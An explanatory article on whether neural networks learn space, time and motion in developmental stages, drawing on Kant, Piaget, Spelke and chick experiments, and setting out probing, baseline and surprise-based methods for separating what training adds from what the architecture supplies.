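# How neural networks acquire concepts of space, time and motion: staged training versus fixed architecture

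## What would it mean for a network to learn space, time and motion in stages?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. Many networks are trained only to predict, for example, the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. Yet researchers can often read from a trained network's internal activity where a city lies, roughly when a person lived or which way a ball is heading. They disagree about where this structure comes from. Part of it may be present in the design before training starts, part may come from the examples, and the course of training could matter as well. Developmental psychologists report that children acquire ideas of space, time and motion in a regular order, and that a child often gives one systematic kind of wrong answer for a while before changing to another. Whether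 networks also acquire these ideas in a regular order, and whether their errors change in a similar way, are separate empirical questions.

### Weights, loss and inductive bias

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after bending it through a fixed curve. The architecture is everything that designers settle before training: the layers, the connections between them, the format of the input and how far back in a sequence the network can look. The weights usually start out random. Training changes them. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the error. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

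new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

This procedure, gradient descent, is the usual way to optimise a network, and a large network goes through a great many such steps. Engineers save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints. Researchers can examine a checkpoint from halfway through training much as a psychologist examines a younger child.

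A very small case shows how the parts interact. A ball rolls along a line, and a network with three weights has to predict its next position from the last two:

next position = a × latest position + b × previous position + c

With a = 2, b = −1 and c = 0, the formula adds the last displacement to the latest position, which correctly predicts the next position of a ball moving at any steady speed. If every ball in the training examples moves one unit to the right per step, these values give zero loss, but so do a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which add one to the latest position and ignore the previous one. The two rules make the same predictions on every training example but different ones for a ball that moves three units per step.

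The choice between them depends on inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others from the same data. Here, gradient descent that starts from weights of zero learns "add one", because among the settings of a linear formula that fit the data equally well, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (2, against 5 for the general rule). The architecture can also rule out a solution entirely. If the network received only the latest position, it could not compute speed with any setting of its weights.

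### Conditions of experience, or constructions of the child?

Kant took up the same question in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that nobody could get the idea of space from experience, because a person must already represent things as in space to perceive them as lying in different places. He argued likewise that events cannot appear simultaneous or successive to someone with no representation of time. He added that people can think of space with no objects in it but cannot represent the absence of space.

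According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Views on Space and Time* (2009), one likely target of Kant's argument was John Locke, who thought that people perceive distances between bodies and add them together to form the idea of one large space. If perceiving a distance already requires the idea of space, people cannot first get that idea by adding distances. The entry cites the philosopher Daniel Warren, who points out that a viewer can see that one light is brighter than another without placing both in a "brightness space", whereas one thing can lie to the left of another only in space.

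Kant held that experience presupposes space and time, but he classed motion as an empirical concept because experience has to supply something movable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not endorse innate ideas in the ordinary sense. His claim concerns what experience presupposes, not when infants acquire concepts. The closest equivalent in a neural network is probably the input format, since images arrive as grids and sentences as ordered sequences before training changes any weights. This format gives the network positions, but not yet any knowledge of where Paris is or how a thrown ball falls.

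The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) thought that children construct these concepts through their own activity. According to Wittmann (2017), his studies of space in the early 1940s were also a philosophical attempt to give geometric intuition a new foundation, after Euclid's geometry had lost its standing as the only valid description of physical space.

By Piaget's own account, his work on time and speed goes back to a question from Albert Einstein. In a 1957 recollection, reprinted in Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago*, Piaget recalled that Einstein asked him in 1928 whether a child's first conception of velocity already includes distance and time or is more primitive. In the foreword to his 1946 book on time, Piaget instead gave the question as whether our intuitive grasp of time is primitive or derived, and whether it is the same as our grasp of velocity. Sauer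 (2019), in *Piaget, Einstein, and the Concept of Time*, cautions that there is no independent record of what Einstein suggested, so the wording is Piaget's.

Piaget's *Physical world of the child* (1972) reports that speed comes first for children, before they understand it as physics defines it, as distance divided by time. Their earliest notion of speed is overtaking. When one moving object is behind another and then in front of it, every child, however young, calls it the faster one. This judgement needs only order (before and after, behind and in front) and no measurement of length or duration. Piaget found a similar sequence in ideas of space. Young children draw squares, circles and triangles alike as closed curves, yet they correctly copy a small circle inside, outside or touching a large one. Perspective and measurement follow later, at nearly the same time. Mathematicians developed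 these ideas in the opposite order, with Euclid's geometry in antiquity and topology, the study of properties such as inside and outside, only in the nineteenth century.

Piaget devised an experiment with two vessels to study how children understand time. A coloured liquid runs in steps from an upper vessel into a lower one of a different shape, and at each step the child marks both water levels on a fresh sheet. The experimenter shuffles the sheets and asks the child to put them in order, then cuts every sheet in half, separating the upper vessel from the lower, shuffles the pieces and asks again. The youngest children cannot order even the whole sheets. Older ones can, but with the cut sheets they typically pair upper and lower halves at random, sort the pairs correctly by one vessel and leave the other vessel's levels out of order. Only children at the last stage break up the pairs and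 line up the falling levels of the upper vessel with the rising levels of the lower one.

Sauer points out that the experimenter opens and closes the valve at will, so the amount of time that passes makes no difference to the task. The child needs to be able to coordinate two sequences of events. On this view, time is a construct and not, as Kant held, a form of sensibility. Peter Damerow, a scholar whose seminar Sauer attended, objected that Piaget's general theory implies that the material means of children's actions are irrelevant to how their thinking develops. Applying this to networks would mean treating the input format as unimportant, but the ball example already shows that it matters.

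### How much is there at the start?

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, credits infants with far more initial structure. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, proposes six systems of core knowledge that emerge early in infancy, work automatically and sit between perception and explicit belief. They represent objects, places, number, the shapes of forms, agents and social beings. After critics questioned what she meant by "innate", Spelke (2024) revised the definition in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*. She calls a system innate if it is present and working at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to, and learned if the learner's encounters with those things shape it. A system could therefore be both innate and learned, if it works at the first encounter and changes through later ones.

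Some of her best evidence comes from disoriented animals. Spelke and Lee (2012), in *Core systems of geometry in animal minds*, review experiments in which a hungry rat sees where food is in a rectangular box and the experimenter then disorients it. The rat digs equally often at the correct corner and at the diagonally opposite one, which has the same geometry. Without training, it tends to ignore a wall of distinctive brightness that would distinguish the two corners. Untrained ants and young children show the same pattern. They all seem to share a system that records the distance and direction of surfaces. The system is limited, since children reorient by the distances of walls but not by their lengths or by the angles of corners.

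A simpler possible explanation is that an animal matches a remembered panoramic image of the box against its current view, without representing surfaces. Spelke and Lee concede that simple matching models reproduce the results in boxes with high walls. But the models fail in arenas whose borders rise only slightly from the floor, where children and chicks still reorient. Even so, the core system falls short of Euclidean geometry. In *Natural Number and Natural Geometry*, Spelke (2011) suggests that children reach abstract geometry by combining the outputs of several core systems, and that this depends in some way on language.

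Other psychologists reject this approach. Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object to rich interpretations of how long babies look at things. Spelke replies that studies of exploratory reaching corroborate the findings about objects, and that studies of newly hatched or newborn animals support many of them. David Moore and David Lewkowicz want researchers to treat every source of stimulation as potentially crucial until they have ruled it out. Spelke calls that standard impossible because no experimenter can remove all stimulation from a living animal. She has a point, but the standard is much easier to meet with networks, because the experimenter controls every input.

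Jean Mandler's theory lies between Piaget's and Spelke's. *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment* (Mandler, 2012) proposes a single innate mechanism, Perceptual Meaning Analysis, in place of separate systems for objects, agents and so on. It redescribes whatever spatial event the infant attends to as a rough sketch. If the infant watches an apple go into a bowl, the output is something like "thing into container". The sketches use a small vocabulary of path, start of path, container, contact, motion, moving out of sight and about a dozen other terms. The input includes timing, but the output is purely spatial, so the start and end of a path appear as parts of the path, not as earlier and later moments.

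The theory also predicts the order in which concepts develop. In *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts*, Mandler (2008) reports that broad concepts such as animal and container precede dog and cup, although infants can see the difference between dogs and cats long before they form the concept of a dog. The psychologist Susan Carey objects that no mechanism of this kind could turn descriptions of motion into the idea of an agent with intentions. Mandler agrees, but answers that it doesn't have to, because such ideas come later, when bodily experience enriches the spatial ones. Her position is close to architectural nativism, the view that the learning machinery is innate while the content of concepts is learned. But her list of primitives is itself innate, so in her theory a little of the content is innate too.

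### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

These positions are hard to tell apart in an ordinary environment. Objects do persist when they pass behind other objects, so an animal that learned this from experience would behave like one that was bound to expect it from the start. Separating the positions requires changing the environment, which Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) did with newly hatched chicks in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. Chicks imprint on the first moving object they see and try to rejoin it, so experimenters can measure where they think it is.

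Eight chicks hatched in darkness and spent four days in chambers where the only object was a red shape moving on a display. In the tests, two virtual screens rose from the floor, and either the shape moved behind one of them or one screen slid over to cover the shape and carried it back to the side. All eight chicks preferred the screen hiding the shape when the shape had moved, and seven did when the screen had moved, although they had never seen one object hide another.

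The second experiment raised four chicks in a natural world and four in an unnatural one. In the natural world, an object that went behind one of two screens was still there when the screen dropped. In the unnatural world, it always turned up behind the other screen. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of examples of its own and none of the other. In the tests, the screens stayed up. A chick that had learned the unnatural world's pattern should have waited at the screen the object did not go behind. But in the first minute all eight birds spent more time at the screen where the object had vanished, and the two groups behaved almost identically.

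Four birds per world is a small sample. Each bird completed well over a thousand trials on average, which makes its individual preference very certain but doesn't make the sample larger. The chicks could also have passed by just heading for the place where they last saw the object. The sliding-screen trials count against this explanation, because the object vanished in the middle and ended up at the side, but Wood and colleagues ran those trials only with chicks from the world without hiding.

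The result satisfies Spelke's definition of innateness because the expectation is present at the first encounter with a hidden object, but it could still have been learned. Wood and colleagues point to two processes that run before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina as compact patches that move on continuous paths, rather like objects. A learning rule also strengthens connections between brain cells according to the timing of their firing, which favours whatever is continuous in time. Together, these processes could train the brain on internally generated data. A critical period that then slows or stops learning would explain why later evidence has no effect, though Wood and colleagues offer this as speculation.

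Experience after hatching still affects chicks' object permanence, which is impaired when they grow up with objects that jump about in plain view. Jumps hidden from view had no effect. Wood and colleagues leave open whether animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly are equally resistant to contrary experience. Human infants are such animals, but unlike chicks they cannot walk to a screen at five days old. Researchers also cannot raise infants in a world where objects teleport, though they can train a network in one.

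### Four accounts of a trained network

A trained network might encode the speed of a ball or the location of a city for several reasons. The architecture could supply the content, as core knowledge would, or it could only constrain what the network learns, ruling out some solutions and making others easier to learn. Optimisation could also explain the encoding, because gradient descent leads the network to learn some things before others. Or the statistics of the data could determine the result, so that any network flexible enough to fit them learns the same encoding. Researchers can test the consequences of each explanation.

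| Account | Untrained network | Half-trained network | Two designs, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture supplies the content | The structure is already there, about as clear as after training | Little change in this structure while other abilities improve | The designs differ from the start and go on differing |
| Architecture constrains learning | Little beyond what the input format provides | Partial structure, sooner in the better-suited design | Similar loss on familiar cases, different answers on new ones |
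| Optimisation produces an order | None | Some abilities nearly complete, others absent, in the same order from different random starts | The same order, perhaps at different speeds |
| Data statistics dictate the result | None | The commonest and most predictable regularities only | Both designs end with much the same structure |

The chick experiment suggests a harder test, which is to train a network on objects that teleport whenever they are hidden. If the architecture supplies persistence, the network should keep predicting continuous paths, as the chicks seemed to. If the network learns persistence from the data, it should learn teleporting just as easily, because the two are equally predictable. A network whose architecture is only biased towards continuity would eventually learn teleporting but need more examples.

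None of this settles whether learning is staged. A stage is a period in which answers follow one rule, and it ends when they start to follow a different one. In the bottle experiment, children at the middle level make a distinctive pattern of errors, putting one vessel in order but jumbling the other. In gradual improvement, errors only become fewer or smaller, without such a pattern. Measurement can hide this difference. If each of a hundred test questions flips from wrong to right at a different moment, the average score rises smoothly, and a gradual change can look sudden if the saved checkpoints are far apart.

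Learning in a child's order is a separate claim from learning in stages. A network could pass through sharp stages in an order that no child shows, or improve smoothly in the order Piaget described. To match his finding about speed, it would have to judge overtaking correctly at a checkpoint where it still fails to judge durations. Finding both abilities at the end of training would not show which came first.

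The rolling ball shows that an order of learning can easily arise without separate stages. When the same three-weight formula is trained on balls of many speeds, only the general rule (2, −1, 0) fits. Suppose the midpoint of the two positions and the speed vary independently around zero, with variances of 100 and 1. Gradient descent reduces the error along each independent component of the input at a rate proportional to that component's variance. The component that the two positions share, which is roughly where the ball is, has a variance of 200. The component in which they differ, which carries the speed, has a variance of 0.5. Training therefore fits the formula to the ball's place 400 times as fast as to its motion. There is still no separate stage for motion, because the contribution of speed grows smoothly from the first step. A half-trained copy predicts positions that fall short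 of where the balls really go.

Optimisation produces that order, but the variances come from the data, and the input format can reverse it. If the same network receives the midpoint and the displacement as its two inputs, with the displacement multiplied by 100, it learns speed first. The four accounts are therefore compatible, and several can apply to one network. On the explanation that Wood and colleagues favour, several also apply to chicks, which combine a learning rule biased towards continuity, internally generated training data, a period after which change becomes difficult, and a continuing need for objects that move smoothly in plain view.

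## How can a test separate what training adds from what the architecture supplies?

A high score from a trained network is consistent with all four accounts. To tell them apart, researchers have to run the same test on the network before training, on a network with a different design, or on a copy trained on altered data. They also have to know what the test measures, which is less obvious than it seems.

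### Reading a map with a linear probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places to Meta's Llama-2 language models and saved the internal activity at the end of each name. At each layer, this activity is a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. They then trained a linear probe, a set of weights that turns the list into a latitude and a longitude, without changing the network itself.

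Write A for the table of activity, with one row per place, and Y for the true coordinates. Ridge regression picks the weights W that make this sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. It minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the places it was trained on. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by predicting each training place from all the others and keeping the value that gave the best predictions.

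They scored the probe on places that it had not seen, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

On unseen places, R² can fall below zero if the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. Even a high R² can leave large errors. If the latitudes in a list had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an R² of 0.9 would leave a typical error of about 8 degrees, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

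A probe can fairly easily pass a test on places left out of its training data at random. Suppose the network has only a yes-or-no signal for each country and no information about where countries are. A probe could give the signal for France a weight of 46 degrees north, the signal for Japan 36, and so on, and put every town at the centre of its country. It would do well on unseen French towns, but it would have learned where France is from the coordinates in its training data, not from the network.

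Leaving out all of France when fitting the probe prevents this, because the probe cannot set a weight for the French signal. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. For each town, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true location than its own predicted position was. Chance is 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the town's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since yes-or-no signals for regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

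### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't reflect the invented tags, so a probe gets them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

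A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real classes and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's score on the real classes is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have learned almost any labelling.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task does not resemble language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation.

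Maps pose a further problem for random labels because each place name appears in the list only once. A probe can memorise a word's random tag and use it when the word recurs in the test, but it cannot predict the random coordinates of a place that was not in its training data. For maps, random labels therefore mainly catch mistakes, such as the same town appearing in both the training and test halves.

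High selectivity also doesn't show that training added anything, because the raw input may already encode the property. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reasonably treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but that can be true without training. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports such a case in a network that learns arithmetic. The classifiers scored at chance on random labels, so they were not memorising, yet they recovered low-order remainders perfectly from an untrained network and even from the bare digits. (In decimal notation, for example, the last digit shows whether a number is even.) The trained network stood out only on quantities that combine several digits.

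### The untrained baseline

The most direct control for architecture is the same network with random weights. Researchers run the same items through it and fit a new probe, since the old one was fitted to the trained network and would probably fail here even if the information were present. They repeat this with several sets of random weights to see how much the score varies by chance.

Researchers were using untrained models for comparison by 2018, when *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) included one with weights drawn between −0.1 and 0.1. In the same year, *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported that an untrained sentence encoder did very well on probes for linguistic properties. One reason is that the encoder received ready-made word vectors. Another is that multiplying these vectors by the same random matrix at every word preserves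 some information about word order.

That encoder was only partly untrained, because its word vectors came from earlier training. The same ambiguity affects tests for maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reruns the place-name probe on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and on 100 copies with random weights everywhere except in the word vectors. The trained word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. This comparison measures what the layers add to the word vectors, but it can't show what the architecture supplies, because the vectors were trained.

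*Dead Salmons* also turns the baseline into a formal test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one application, probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a widely studied language model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. In the place-name test, the last trained layers passed, at about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. The improvement itself was small, and that figure is so large mainly because the random copies hardly differ from one another.

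Training can change a network a great deal even when probes score about the same on the trained network and an untrained baseline. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares trained and untrained versions of a network that designs molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and probe scores for no property differed by more than 0.036. But only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists could make.

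The baseline controls for the architecture but not for the data. To control for the data, researchers fit a much simpler model to the same examples. For video, this could be a rule that moves each object by its last displacement. For text, it could be a static word embedding, which already recovers rough positions for well-known cities. If the simple model matches the network, the regularity is easy to get from the data and the network's layers are not needed to explain it, though the network may still have reached the same answers in another way.

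### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that this task doesn't require. In tests with artificial data, probes recovered such properties with accuracy well above chance, even when the properties were distributed at random.

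To test for use, researchers change the activity and watch the output. One method, steering, adds a chosen direction v to the activity h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α scales the added direction. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) apply this method to sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They add the direction for a different spatial relation and count how often that relation then appears in the model's text.

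Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single units instead. One unit in the smallest Llama-2 model tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the unit at a series of values. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They then set the unit to zero and looked for the words in Wikipedia that the model predicted much worse. Only two of the ten worst cases were digits of a year, and most of the others were parts of titles. The unit therefore influences predicted dates, but is hardly dedicated to them.

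Negative results are harder to interpret because, as *Dead Salmons* points out, removing a component can leave behaviour unchanged if another pathway compensates. Positive results need a control, since a strong enough push in any direction will disturb the output. Pushes of the same size in random directions show how much of the effect is just disturbance. Even a clean intervention shows only that the network uses the information, not whether training or the architecture supplied it.

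### Surprise at impossible events

A violation-of-expectation test shows infants two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and compares how long they look at each. For a video network, the test compares prediction error instead of looking time, so it needs no probe.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, apply this to V-JEPA, a network from Meta. One part of V-JEPA turns frames into lists of numbers, and another predicts the lists for frames it has not received. Surprise at time t is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

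surprise(t) = ‖predicted list − actual list‖₁

Networks that assign a probability to each possible continuation allow another definition, the negative log-likelihood:

surprise = −log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Prediction error has no fixed unit because it depends on the scale of the numbers in the network's lists, so an error of 0.6 in one network can't be compared with 0.6 in another. Networks can be compared on which video in a pair produces more surprise, and researchers usually score that. They average the surprise over each video and count the pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing gives 50%.

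Pairing matters because much of the surprise is unrelated to physics. A cluttered scene is harder to predict than an empty one, but both videos in a matched pair contain the same clutter, so its effect cancels out. Single videos are harder to judge, and Garrido and colleagues got better results for them using the highest surprise instead of the average. In tests of whether hidden objects persist, the average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, while the highest surprise was 0.61 and 0.58.

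The cancelling works only if the two videos match in everything else. If a ball appears from nowhere in every impossible video, those videos also contain more movement, and a network whose error grows with movement would get every pair right. If the ball vanished instead, the same network would get every pair wrong. Designers can prevent this by building sets of four videos. In one possible video the ball is present throughout, and in the other it is absent throughout. They cut both while a screen hides the ball's location and swap the second halves, which makes one impossible video where the ball appears and one where it vanishes. Each frame then occurs equally often in the possible and impossible videos, so adding up the error for each kind removes the effect of movement.

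Some benchmarks are less carefully controlled. Garrido and colleagues ran 20 untrained networks on each set of videos. These scored about 51% for object permanence on IntPhys, which aligns its pairs pixel by pixel. On GRASP, whose videos were designed to be judged one at a time, they averaged 58% on whether objects need support, with wide variation. A trained network's score of 58% for that property is therefore no evidence that training added anything.

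The choice of settings can also raise a score. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the network its best result, and reported that result. The best of several chance-level scores is usually above 50%, so the comparison is fair only if the baseline's settings were chosen the same way. Small differences are also unreliable. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, plotted surprise frame by frame on a newer benchmark and found nearly the same curve for the possible and impossible videos, whether or not the network had classified the pair correctly. They conclude that scoring by averages is highly sensitive to noise.

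### Following a measure through training

To find out when structure appears, researchers repeat one measurement at successive checkpoints. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, did this for nine language tasks over two million training steps of BERT, from five random starts. The earliest trained checkpoint available to them came after 20,000 steps, 1% of the way through training, and by then many tasks were already close to their final level. So they repeated the early training and saved 29 more checkpoints. Most of the rise fell between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Anyone who treated the first public checkpoint as untrained would have credited the architecture with what the network had learned in training.

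Comparing the curves of different tasks is riskier than following the curve of one. In their results, grammatical word classes reached 90% of their final score within about 10,000 steps, while grammatical links between words took about 100,000. That suggests word classes are learned first, but the tasks differ in how many answers they offer, how hard the test items are and how high a linear probe can score. The probe for answering questions stayed near its 50% chance level throughout because the task was too complex for it. A threshold like "90% of the final score" is meaningless in such a case, since a task that goes from 50% to 55% has passed the 90% mark (49.5%) before training starts.

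It helps to compare a trained network with its untrained version. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measure how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers and the probe itself, as a percentage of the bits required with the untrained network. A more consistent encoding takes fewer bits, so this measure can keep improving after accuracy levels off.

The choice of metric can make steady progress look like a long standstill followed by a jump. Suppose a network must give ten successive positions of a ball, and only perfect runs count. If its probability of getting each position right is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 at six evenly spaced checkpoints, and the errors are independent, it completes 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 100% of the runs.

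A smooth metric can still show when a model learned to use a concept in its output rather than when it learned to represent it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a Pythia model phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred "are" to "is". By training step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether the subject was plural, but the model's choices were still at chance. Probes on the prompt words alone stayed near chance, so the information did not come straight from the input. The delay came at least partly from the readout, the last set of weights, which turns internal activity into a score for each word and also has to be learned. The researchers then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the models' choices caught up with the probe sooner,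 and the final loss barely changed.

The order in which a network seems to acquire concepts can therefore depend partly on a technical setting when researchers judge it from outputs. If they use probes instead, they may credit the network with abilities it does not yet show. Piaget based his sequences on children's answers, so a network's answers are the closer comparison. Even a real jump in those answers counts as a stage only if the rule behind them changes. Detecting that change requires items on which the old and new rules disagree, such as a ball moving faster than any in training.

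### An invented example

Suppose a network learns to predict the next frame in videos of a moving ball, and a linear probe then estimates the ball's position from the network's activity on new videos. In this invented example, the probe's R² is 0.40 when the network has random weights, 0.45 after training on videos with shuffled frames, and 0.90 after normal training.

The 0.40 comes from the architecture and the input format together. Layers with random weights can preserve the approximate position of a bright patch in the image. A probe on the raw pixels would show how much the layers contribute. If it also reaches 0.40, the layers add nothing that a linear probe can detect.

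The difference between 0.40 for untrained copies and 0.45 for copies trained on scrambled video may be due to chance. If the untrained copies range from 0.36 to 0.44 and the scrambled-video copies from 0.41 to 0.49, the ranges overlap, and we would need many more copies to be sure of a difference. If the difference is real, it is what training adds when the order of frames is useless, such as better edge detection.

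The increase from 0.45 to 0.90 supports the main conclusion. The two networks have the same design, frames and number of training steps, so the order of the frames must account for the difference. The effect could be indirect, though, because the next frame of a scrambled video is unpredictable and the network may have learned little of anything from it. A second probe, for the ball's colour, would help to check this. If the scrambled-video network also does badly on colour, scrambling damaged learning in general.

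R² values from different networks are not shares of a whole, so scores of 0.40 for the random network and 0.90 for the trained one do not show that 44% of the ability is innate. Training may have discarded the random network's encoding and built another. The architecture could also limit what training achieves, since another design might reach only 0.60 on the same videos. Testing this requires a second network with a different architecture, and the other claims need separate tests.

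| Test | Result | What the result refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Same measurement on untrained networks | They do no better than the raw input or chance, and the trained network does far better | Architecture supplies the content |
| Same design, trained on altered data | The structure vanishes, or follows the altered data | Architecture supplies the content |
| Same design, trained on altered data | The structure persists although the data contradict it | Data statistics dictate the result |
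| Two designs, same data, similar loss | Different answers on new cases | Data statistics dictate the result |
| Two designs, same data, similar loss | Same answers on new cases | Architecture constrains learning, as far as these two designs differ |
| Simpler model of the same data | It does as well as the network | The claim that the structure requires the network's architecture |
| Checkpoints from several random starts | Abilities appear in a different order each time | Optimisation produces an order |
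| Whole groups left out of the probe's training | The score falls to chance | The claim that the probe found a map and not group labels |
| Intervention on the probe's direction | No more effect than a random direction, with other pathways also blocked | The claim that the network uses the information |
| Smooth metric at closely spaced checkpoints | The jump disappears, and no rule changes | The claim that learning is staged |

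## What spatial and temporal structure does a network have before training?

The activity of an untrained network with random weights can depend systematically on where something is in an image, how many words came earlier or how long ago a signal arrived. The reasons differ between architectures, and short calculations can show most of them.

### Convolution and the edge of the image

A convolutional network, a long-standing design for image recognition, applies the same small filters at every location of an image. A filter is a little grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network multiplies the pixels under the filter by these weights and adds up the results. Since the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance. If T is a shift and f is the convolution, then

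f(T(image)) = T(f(image))

What a convolutional network learns about cats on the left of an image also applies to cats on the right, which is a strong inductive bias about space. But a filter's output depends only on the pattern under it, so this equivariance alone gives no information about location.

The equation breaks down at the edges. A filter centred on the outermost pixel has nothing under one side, so engineers usually pad the image with a border of zeros. Suppose the image is a row of seven identical pixels, and the filter adds each value to its two neighbours:

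| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The input is uniform, but by the third layer each value depends on its distance from the nearest end. With an asymmetric filter, the values would also differ between the left and right ends.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for this effect in VGG and ResNet networks already trained to classify photographs. They froze the weights and trained a small readout to output the same ramp for every photograph, with values rising from left to right. On new photographs, the output's correlation with the ramp was 0.74 for VGG and 0.93 for ResNet, compared with 0.01 for a readout trained on the raw image. Both networks' correlations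 were even higher on a plain white image. Removing the padding from VGG lowered its correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. Adding two rings of zero padding to the raw-image readout raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.40.

Both networks were trained, so their scores reflect both padding and the effect of training on how the networks use it. A version of VGG trained to label every pixel, a task in which location helps, reached 0.98. So padding supplies a cue to location, and training seems to strengthen that cue when it helps with the task. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude that networks without padding cannot encode position. But the score of 0.38 without padding in the earlier experiment suggests that some other cue remained, at least in a network whose weights had been trained with padding.

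### Word order without position encodings

Most language models are transformers, which process a sequence through a mechanism called attention. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position m, attention computes a weighted average:

output(m) = Σₙ a(m,n) v(n)

Here v(n) is a vector computed from the token at position n. The weights a(m,n) add up to 1 and depend on how well the tokens at positions m and n match. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so if every token can attend to every other, the output for "bit" is the same in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

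Engineers usually give transformers information about token order through position encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compare three kinds in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector, built from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, to each token's vector. Learned encodings add a trainable vector for each position. ALiBi lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance. Sinusoidal encodings and ALiBi give a network information about order and distance before training. Learned encodings give it less structure because they usually begin as random vectors, which distinguish position 5 from position 6 but don't show that the two are neighbours. Similar choices about format and how much past input a network can use also matter in models of planetary motion.

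Haviv and colleagues also trained models with no position encoding at all. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the right one. Their largest model reached 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with learned encodings. But leaving out the encoding worked only for models that predict the next token. A model that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides had a perplexity of 147 without encodings and about 4 with them.

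The difference comes from the causal mask, which allows each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens came before. Their probes recovered position from the trained model's middle layers about as well as from a model with learned encodings. The model also used this information, since shuffling the earlier tokens raised its loss from about 4 to about 11.

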